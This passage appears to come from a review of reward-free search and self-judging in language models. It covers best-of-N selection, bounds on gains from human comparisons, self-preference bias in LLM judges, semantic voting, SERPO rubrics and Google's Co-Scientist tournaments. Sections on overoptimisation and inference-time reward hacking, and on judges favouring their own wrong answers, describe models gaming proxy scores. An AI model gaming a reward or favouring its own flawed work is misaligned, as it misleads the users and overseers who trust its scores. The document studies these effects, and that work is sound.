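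| Cost to run | Milliseconds to millions of processor-hours | Usually one model call per candidate | Nothing extra for votes, many model calls for repeated judging |
| Errors independent of the generator's | Mostly | Partly | No |

A check's independence from the generator matters most when the generator often makes the same mistake. If a model misreads a programming problem in most of its samples, it will probably misread it again when judging them, but those programs will still fail a test written by a person. A test written by the same model may contain the same misreading. Reward models are only partly independent, because developers usually build them from language models trained on similar text.

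The resources needed to run a check vary more than any other entry in the table. Maheswaran and colleagues give the example of nuclear fusion research, where a single study of the plasma in a reactor can take more than 120 million processor-hours. A search can't run a check like that on every candidate.

### How far human comparisons go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much a set of human comparisons can improve a model's outputs. In their theory, the quality of each possible response comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. People compare M pairs of responses, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The search may move the model's output distribution by at most K, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. Average quality can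 then rise by at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so more searching stops helping once the information in the comparisons is used up. For best-of-N selection, Wahi cites a bound on K of at most log N − (N − 1)/N. With 64 candidates this is about 3.2, which allows a gain of 2.5σ. With 1,000 comparisons, if only 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the data allow about the same gain, and more candidates would add almost nothing.

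Adding more data raises the data limit slowly. If every response is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained much smaller reward models on the labels. The predicted curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, although simulated raters are probably more consistent than people.

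The formula allows no improvement without comparisons, because the theory assumes that the original model's choice among responses is unrelated to their quality. Reward-free search assumes the opposite, that the model has already learned to tell good responses from bad ones.

### Overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the same kind of simulation. They trained small reward models on labels from a larger "gold" one, which represented true quality. As they optimised harder against a small model, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, they described the gold score with the curve

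d(α − βd), where d = √K.

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. Because α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, the researchers could predict the peak gold score.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest-scoring candidate is often one whose score is too high, just as the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

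Suppose 1% of candidates have a flaw that makes them wrong but earns them the highest score. Half of the others are right, and the score ranks these above the wrong ones. A single candidate is right about 50% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of six raises this to 93%, but choosing the highest-scoring of 100 lowers it to 37%, because 100 candidates usually include a flawed one.

Searching with an imperfect score doesn't always reduce true quality. Khalaf and colleagues list four patterns as the search becomes stronger: true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They present a theorem that true quality can change direction at most once under certain conditions, which best-of-N meets.

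The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the candidates in the bottom half by score are wrong, the next 40% are right, the next 9% are wrong and the top 1% are right. Best-of-N accuracy rises from 41% with one candidate to 63% with three, falls to 29% with 25, and then rises to 95% with 300. The result does hold for best-of-N if true quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. Without that condition, a fall in accuracy doesn't rule out a later rise with a larger pool.

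### Whether going reward-free avoids the problem

The example with the 1% flaw works the same way whether the score comes from a reward model or from the generator. Selecting by self-generated scores has produced the same decline. Choosing GPT-OSS-20B's most confident programs eventually lowered accuracy as the pool grew, and in the essay experiment the judge's scores stayed high while human scores fell. Without a reward model, search therefore overoptimises the model's own judgement instead.

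Self-judging may also make the problem appear sooner. A self-judge is likely to overrate the mistakes that the generator makes often, and even a small pool contains those. A separate reward model also misjudges some outputs, but the generator may produce them so rarely that they appear only in a large pool.

A developer can correct a reward model by collecting human comparisons of the outputs it overrates and retraining it on them. To correct a self-generated signal, the developer has to change the prompt, the way the search uses the signal, or the model itself.

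Majority voting is less vulnerable to rare flaws than scoring is, because flawed samples that make up 1% of a large pool can't form a majority. Its accuracy tends to level off as the pool grows, instead of falling sharply.

### A trained reward model against the model's own signals

Buvanesh and colleagues compared a reward model with two self-generated signals in tree search, which uses the signal to choose which unfinished solutions to continue. GPT-OSS-20B wrote up to 2,048 tokens of each solution at a time. In the version with SCORPIO, the same model then rated the unfinished solutions in groups over three rounds, and the search dropped the lowest-rated quarter. After four stages, the search completed the remaining solutions and chose among them.

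In another version, the process reward model ThinkPRM-1.5B supplied the ratings. The third method was DeepConf, the confidence filter by Fu and colleagues. DeepConf needs no judge calls, so Buvanesh and colleagues gave it twice as many initial solutions to keep the compute comparable.

On competition mathematics from 2024, SCORPIO and DeepConf reached similar accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B already solved most of these problems in one attempt, so a signal that took little compute was enough. On LiveCodeBench, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 10 points higher than the better of the other two methods. Rating each unfinished solution three times instead of once added 2 to 6 points across the models and tasks tested.

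Buvanesh and colleagues believe that ThinkPRM did worse on programming because it was trained on mathematical data. They didn't test this, and ThinkPRM-1.5B's size could matter as much, since it has less than a tenth of the generator's parameters. They also priced its tokens at the generator's rate, which probably overstates its cost, and gave it only four chances to prune, whereas its developers had allowed up to 20 steps. The experiment shows that a capable model's own judgement can be more useful than a small reward model trained for another kind of task, but not how self-judgement compares with a reward model of equal size trained on code.

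### Circle packing without running the programs

Maheswaran and colleagues tested Squeeze Evolve, their method for dividing recombination between a cheap and an expensive model, on a problem that AlphaEvolve had also been applied to. The task is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. Each candidate is a program that computes a packing. AlphaEvolve runs the programs and uses their results to guide the search, while Squeeze Evolve used only the models' confidence.

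| Method | Runs programs during the search | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | Yes | 2.635982 |
| Squeeze Evolve | No | 2.635896 |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes | 2.635862 |
| OpenEvolve | Yes | 2.634292 |

Squeeze Evolve's result was not entirely reward-free. At the end, Maheswaran and colleagues drew 128 programs from the pool, favouring those with high confidence, and reported the best true score among them, which can only be found by running the programs. The figure therefore resembles coverage, and the program that confidence alone would have returned could score much lower.

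The published program also does a lot of searching itself. It tries hundreds of starting layouts, calculates the best possible radii for each, and makes 1,800 random adjustments to each of the six most promising. It can score every packing exactly. So the language models had to write a good optimiser, which then used that score to find the packing.

Leaving out the check has no practical advantage here, because a computer can test a packing of 26 circles almost instantly. The result matters more as evidence that confidence might guide a search when each test takes a lot of time or money. Maheswaran and colleagues found that confidence was only weakly correlated with the true score, yet the average and best programs improved over 50 rounds.

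### What the search itself costs

Reward-free search needs no check but can require far more generation. According to Maheswaran and colleagues, plain recombination can use 500 to 700 times as many tokens as a single answer. Their usual setting, with 16 candidates and ten rounds, writes only 160 solutions, so the figure probably includes the solutions that the model reads. It reads four before writing each of the 144 solutions after the first 16, which adds another 576.

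Recombination with the expensive model alone cost 1.3 to 3.3 times as much as Squeeze Evolve, which was still much more expensive than generating a single answer. The largest saving was on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, where using GPT-5 mini for the first pool and GPT-OSS-20B for all the recombination cut the cost from $0.52 to $0.16 per question, but accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.8%. In a test on AIME 2025, GPT-5 mini also recombined the least confident groups. Compared with using GPT-5 mini alone, this cut the cost from $0.89 to $0.50, and accuracy was 95.4% instead of 94.2%.

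The same approach was competitive with outside feedback on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. One attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 88.1% of them at $0.98 per puzzle. Recombining only the groups whose answers differed raised accuracy from 93.3% to 97.5% and cut the cost of recombination from $28.85 to $7.74 per puzzle. Two systems that write and run code scored 95.1% at $8.71 per puzzle and 97.9% at $11.77. The top two scores, 97.5% and 97.9%, differ by less than one puzzle out of 120.

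A reliable check can reduce the total resources a search uses, because the search can stop at the first success. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time needs five attempts on average. Even if each check uses 30 times the resources of writing a solution, five attempts with checks use about as much as writing 155 solutions, slightly fewer than plain recombination writes. On a problem with a 1% success rate, the same check would be worthwhile only if it used far fewer resources or the answer were very valuable.

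### Test-Time Self-Play with weaker and weaker checks

Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, varied the strength of the check on a programming problem from a full test suite down to nothing. Their own method trains a model on practice problems that it writes for itself, without checking any answer to the problem it has to solve:

1. A proposer reads the target problem and writes a program for a related practice problem.
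2. The proposer writes a problem statement and test inputs to fit that program, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the correct outputs.
3. A solver attempts the practice problem eight times. Each attempt earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training updates both the proposer and the solver, and the cycle repeats up to 50 times.
5. The solver writes its answers to the target problem.

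The proposer and solver both use Qwen3-8B, each with its own small set of trainable weights. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|s − 1/2|. This reward is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails, which favours practice problems at the edge of the solver's ability. For one target problem about greatest common divisors, the practice problems included counting how many numbers in a list each divisor divides.

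The test used 28 LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B solved sometimes, but less than 70% of the time. Self-play with no check on the target problem raised accuracy by 35 points, presumably over the original model's average of about 27%. Voting could have solved at most 36% of the problems, because the correct program was the most common one for only ten of the 28. On those ten, voting did slightly better than self-play.

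Self-play hardly helped on the nine problems that the original model solved at most 10% of the time. With a strong check, plain sampling was slightly better on these, because the check could pick out a rare correct program.

Yoshiyama and colleagues report that self-play was the best method at every strength of check and that its accuracy hardly changed as the check weakened. However, their accuracy score measures different things at different strengths of check. Each method submits eight programs, the check removes some, and the score is the share of the remaining programs that are correct. With no check, the score is average accuracy. With a perfect check, it is 1 whenever any of the eight programs is correct, so it measures coverage.

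The scoring also favours self-play when the check is strong. If the check rejects all eight programs, self-play keeps its score from the most recent round in which a program passed. With a perfect check, that score is always 1, while plain sampling gets 0 in the same situation. The rule has no effect when there is no check, so the 35-point gain is the most reliable result.

That gain takes a lot of computation. Each training round includes 384 attempts at practice problems, or 19,200 over 50 rounds, all for one target problem. Most of the improvement came in the first ten rounds.

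The method is only partly reward-free. It gets no outside information about its answers to the target problem, but the Python interpreter is an external check on the practice problems, and the interpreter's results set the training rewards. The method would be harder to use for essays or legal advice, where no interpreter can supply the right answer to a practice question.

### Partial checks

A few tests can reject many of the wrong programs that a full suite would reject. Yoshiyama and colleagues built checks that rejected about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs using an average of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.5 tests per problem, compared with about 40 in the full suite. But they chose the tests after seeing which programs were wrong, so a user who picks one or two tests without that knowledge may get a much weaker check.

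If 25% of the programs in a pool are right, a check that accepts all of these but rejects three quarters of the wrong ones raises the share of right programs to 57%. The search still relies on the model's own judgement to choose among the programs that pass, and the wrong ones that remain may be the hardest to recognise as wrong. A search that uses such a check is a hybrid, like Duel-Evolve on programming problems. It is not reward-free, because the check gives it outside information about each candidate.

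A small labelled set can instead help decide how much to search. HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, uses outputs with both proxy and true scores to find the number of candidates at which true quality peaks. It can also tune soft best-of-N, which chooses candidate i with probability proportional to e^(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its score. If three candidates score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 and λ is 5, it chooses them 62%, 37% and 1% of the time. A smaller λ makes the choice depend less on the scores, which may be wrong.

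Labels used this way can prevent a collapse without improving the judge. They contain no information about the candidates for a new question, so the search can still run without a reward, although its settings were chosen using labels. With 100 labelled questions and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 5 points, so a large decline would be detectable but one of two or three points would not. The chosen setting may also be wrong for questions harder than the labelled ones.

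Labels can also calibrate a confidence score, which helps a user decide when to ask a person or run a stronger check. But if calibration doesn't change the order of the scores, the search returns the same candidate.

Even a search that uses labels throughout doesn't always do better, since Duel-Evolve scored higher than the label-aided GEPA.

Expert answers can serve as a standard where nobody has written a check. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained one model both to answer questions and to act as a critic. The critic sees an expert's answer and the model's answer, and must pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The model receives a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and can receive a smaller one for a tie.

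Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a critic that compares its answers with an expert's beat the best method without a checker by 13.7 points on a version of Countdown, and nearly matched training with a checker. On a broader set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 8.2 points higher than the best method without a checker. The training is not reward-free, because the critic is a learned reward model. On mathematics, the expert answers also work partly as an answer key, since reaching the same result as the expert is good grounds for a tie.

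## Tasks without a checkable answer

Training against expert answers still requires an expert who has answered similar questions. There may be no such answers for personal advice, an essay or a new research idea, and nobody can look up whether the search returned the right candidate. The search then optimises for the judge's opinion, so its value to the user depends on how good that opinion is.

Three different claims could support using such a judge. The first is that it is consistent, giving the same verdict when asked again or when the answers change places. The second is that it agrees with people who read the same answers. The third is that it picks the better answers, such as advice that helps those who follow it or ideas that experiments later support. None of these claims guarantees the next. A judge that always picks the longer essay is perfectly consistent but may disagree with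 readers, and readers may agree with a judge about medical advice because both favour confident writing, whether or not the advice helps.

### Self-preference bias

A judge model shows self-preference bias only when it favours its own text more than the quality justifies. This is hard to measure, since a strong model may choose its own essays because they are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that ordinary win rates cannot distinguish this from bias.

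Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated legitimate from harmful self-preference by using tasks with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models on competition mathematics, general knowledge and short programming tasks. The researchers then examined the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. The legitimate share is the percentage of times that a judge was right when it chose its own answer. The harmful rate is how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong.

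| Judge | Measure | Mathematics | Knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Legitimate share | 97.3% | 84.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful rate | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Legitimate share | 96.6% | 88.8% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Harmful rate | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |

Qwen's high figures are compatible because it was seldom the one that was wrong. Suppose a model wrote the right answer in 90 of 100 such pairs, and chose its own answer in 88 of those 90 and in nine of the other ten. Its legitimate share would be 88/97, or 91%, and its harmful rate 90%. A judge that always chose its own answer would have a legitimate share of 90% here, so a high share mostly reflects a good generator. The harmful rate is a better measure of the judge, but Qwen's 86% for mathematics probably rests on few cases, because it is an unweighted average over seven opponents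 and the rate against five of them was exactly 100%.

Reasoning before the verdict reduced the harm. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B's harmful rate fell from 71% to 56% when it reasoned step by step. The rate was 35% for a version trained for long reasoning, but that version also judged a different set of answers. On knowledge questions, step-by-step reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate only from 48% to 41%, perhaps because reasoning can expose algebra errors more easily than misremembered facts.

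A high harmful rate could also have little to do with authorship, because a model that makes a mistake may accept the same mistake from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. If a judge accepted its own wrong answers 86% of the time and comparable ones from another model 80% of the time, self-preference would be only six percentage points.

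Chen and colleagues expect the pattern to carry over to subjective tasks, partly because an essay also contains facts and logic that a judge can get wrong. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a later study of medical answers, supports them. It reports that all eight judges it tested ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. The size of the effect did not follow ability, as Opus gave the best answers overall but two GPT models favoured themselves more.

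In most reward-free search, one model writes every candidate. If that model also judges them, any preference for its own text applies to all of them equally and cannot decide the ranking. A blind spot that the judge shares with the writer, or a preference for a certain style, can decide it.

Self-preference could still indirectly affect the choice among a model's own answers if it comes from judges favouring text they find predictable, because some of those answers are more predictable than others. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found clear self-preference on programming tasks even when it compared only the most predictable texts, so predictability is at most part of the cause. In a pool with several authors, both self-preference and shared blind spots can change the winner.

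### Voting on meaning

Semantic voting avoids asking the model for an opinion. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, use a small embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of answer aⱼ in a set A of answers is its average similarity to the others:

S(aⱼ) = (1/|A|) Σ sim(aⱼ, aₖ), summed over k ≠ j.

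The method first discards outliers by keeping only the largest cluster of answers. It then selects the answer most similar to the others in that cluster. For example, if three translations remain, with similarities of 0.9 (A and B), 0.8 (A and C) and 0.6 (B and C), it selects A.

The embedding model comes from outside the generator, but nobody trained it to judge quality, so the method is loosely reward-free. Jiang and colleagues used the scores to train models without labels. For each input, the generator produced 64 answers and learned to prefer the highest-scoring to the lowest-scoring. They tested six small models on translation into English and on summarisation, using automatic measures that mostly compare an output with a human reference text.

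Of 66 scores, 64 rose, one stayed the same and one fell by 0.1. Training on the model's own grades was far less stable. It cut Llama-8B's score for news summaries from 20.7 to 0.1, while semantic voting left it at 20.7. Reversing the preferences usually made models worse than before training, which is good evidence that an answer's closeness to the other answers carries information about its quality.

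Models that were already competent gained little. None of Llama-8B's scores rose by as much as one point. The larger gains were in models with low starting scores, some of which may have learned mainly to produce a usable answer.

Translation also suits the method unusually well because good translations of a sentence resemble one another, while good essays on a topic may not. A search for the most typical essay would discard an original one along with the bad ones and keep any omission that most of the drafts share. Embeddings can also fail to capture a small difference that reverses a piece of advice, such as a single "not".

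### Rubrics that the model writes for itself

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERPO*, argue that agreement among answers is a poor guide to advice. In their example, a woman in her third trimester asks about headaches that will not go away. Most answers might recommend rest and water, but persistent headaches at that stage can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that needs a same-day check. They propose that the model write its own marking criteria for each question.

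SERPO also trains without labels. A frozen copy of the original model writes a rubric from the question alone. The model in training writes eight answers, and a frozen judge estimates the probability that each answer meets each criterion. SERPO ranks the answers by the weighted average of these probabilities and stores a good, a middling and a bad answer with clearly separated scores. Periodically, the rubric writer is given the stored answers and proposes new criteria to explain the differences between them. The scores under the updated rubric then serve as rewards.

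A criterion's weight depends on its usefulness, which is

d = 4 · Var(z) · max(0, (C − D)/P).

Here z is the criterion's score for each stored answer. Out of P pairs of answers, the criterion orders C the same way as the stored ranking and D the opposite way. Suppose a criterion gives the good, middling and bad answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The variance of these scores is about 0.107 and all three pairs match the stored ranking, so d is about 0.43. If the criterion gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 instead, d is zero, and the method deletes the criterion if it stays among the weakest for three rounds.

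This makes the procedure partly circular, because the stored ranking came from the earlier criteria. If those criteria reward a reassuring tone, a new criterion that penalises false reassurance will rank the answers in the opposite order and lose its influence. The method can refine the model's first idea of a good answer, but it is poorly suited to reversing it.

The tests used 500 health questions from HealthBench and ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. GPT-5.1 scored the final answers out of 100 using each benchmark's official rubric, which SERPO had no access to. Wang and colleagues report no human scoring.

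| Training signal | HealthBench, 4B model | HealthBench, 9B model | ResearchQA, 4B model | ResearchQA, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.3 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 68.6 |
| Vote on the main recommendation | 34.3 | 53.8 | 57.9 | 67.4 |
| Vote on individual claims | 43.7 | 60.9 | 69.4 | 79.5 |
| SERPO | 49.8 | 65.3 | 77.6 | 83.2 |
| Outside judge with the official rubric | 56.1 | 68.4 | 82.7 | 90.2 |

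SERPO's largest gains were 20.6 points on HealthBench and 20.3 on ResearchQA. Self-preference can't explain them, because GPT-5.1, which graded the answers, wrote none of them. Preferences shared by language models might explain some of the gains. The models also trained on the test questions, though without the answers.

Gains were smaller on tests with an answer key. After training on HealthBench, accuracy on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, rose by 0.9 and 1.5 points for the two models. After training on ResearchQA, accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond science questions rose by 6.1 and 2.0 points. The smaller gains are unsurprising, since such tests measure knowledge more than the quality of advice. But these are the only results here that weren't graded by a model.

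Much of the HealthBench gain came from the first rubric. With that rubric left unchanged, the 4B model still reached 43.5, a gain of 11 points compared with 17.5 under the full method. But its answers across three benchmarks grew to 2.3 times their original length, compared with 1.4 times under the full method. Updating the rubric therefore seems to have limited padding as well as raised the score.

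### Tournaments of research ideas

The best-known open-ended search is Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes scientific hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of Gemini 2.0 agents that write, criticise and combine hypotheses, then rank them in a tournament. Each hypothesis starts with a chess-style Elo rating of 1200 and gains or loses points in pairwise comparisons. For the leading hypotheses, the model simulates a debate between scientists before it picks a winner. The system also searches the web and can take reviews from human experts, so only the ranking comes close to being reward-free.

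Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's later hypotheses had higher ratings than its earlier ones, but the model gave those ratings itself, so they don't show that the later hypotheses were better. In another tournament, its ideas overtook those of other models and the best guesses of human experts, but Gemini judged the mixed pool, and self-preference could have raised Co-Scientist's ratings.

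One of several external tests of the ranking used GPQA-Diamond. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right on 78.4% of the questions. So the tournament tracks quality when questions have definite answers.

The evidence is weaker for real research ideas. Gottweis and colleagues had the system try to rediscover hypotheses from recent biology papers, and checked whether its reviews scored correct ideas higher than incorrect ones. Ordinary reviews did so about 52% of the time, and reviews guided by earlier ones about 60%, where chance is 50%. The tournament's debates may do better than these reviews. The reviewer was particularly poor at judging novelty without web search. It gave already published ideas an average of 6.1 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 2.4 when it could search.

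Experts also compared Co-Scientist with three other models on 11 research goals, without knowing which system had written what. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but four systems ranked at random would average 2.5 each. Four model judges, including two from OpenAI, also preferred it, so a preference for Gemini's own text can't be the whole explanation. These comparisons show which system people and other models prefer overall, but not whether an idea at the top of the tournament is better than one in the middle.

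Oncologists chose five drugs to test in the laboratory from 30 top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. Of three more novel candidates, only KIRA6 had a clear effect. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while non-cancerous control cells needed 180 nanomolar for the same effect, but two other leukaemia lines needed far higher doses than the control cells. In a separate test, the top-ranked explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria matched a discovery that the researchers had made but not yet published.

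These results are evidence that the system can produce good ideas. They are much weaker evidence that its ranking works, because experts picked the drugs and nobody tested low-ranked candidates for comparison. The bacterial result is the best evidence for the ranking, since the system ranked the matching idea first, but it is a single case.

### Whose preferences guide the search

Reward-free search still depends on people's values when it ranks answers that can't be checked. Suppose one candidate answer advises a user to leave a secure job and another advises staying. Both can be sound, and ranking them requires a view about how much security matters. Without labels, that view must come from the judge's training or prompt. The training reflects the people who rated earlier outputs and the companies that instructed them, while the prompt depends on whoever wrote it. For health questions,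 SERPO prompts for criteria on correctness, safety, completeness and communication. For research questions, it also prompts for citations where the question needs them.

Search can also strengthen those values. Repeated verdicts remove noise when a question has one right answer, but on a matter of taste they turn a slight leaning, such as a preference for cautious advice, into a much stronger one.

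Relying on the model still makes sense where human labels are scarce or unreliable. Few people can judge a new hypothesis about leukaemia, and their time is expensive. In the leukaemia study, experts spent less than an hour setting the goal and about three hours reviewing the results. Hurried or inexpert raters may also reward length and confidence, and a reward model trained on many raters blends their tastes. A user can instead write a personal standard into the judge's prompt and reread it later. Official rubrics can also be too narrow. On all four tests outside each model's training questions, SERPO beat training with an external judge and the official rubric by 0.8 to 2.6 points.

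The model learned its preferences largely from human labels, so searching without new labels doesn't remove the faults of the old ones. A written standard helps only as far as the model applies it as the user meant. The same preferences may also affect a very large number of users, and Gottweis and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could make research directions more alike.

The remaining safeguard is the reader's ability to judge the result, which varies a great deal. An oncologist who sees 30 drug candidates can reject the poor ones, but someone who asks for medical advice usually sees only one answer, and they asked because they could not judge the matter themselves.
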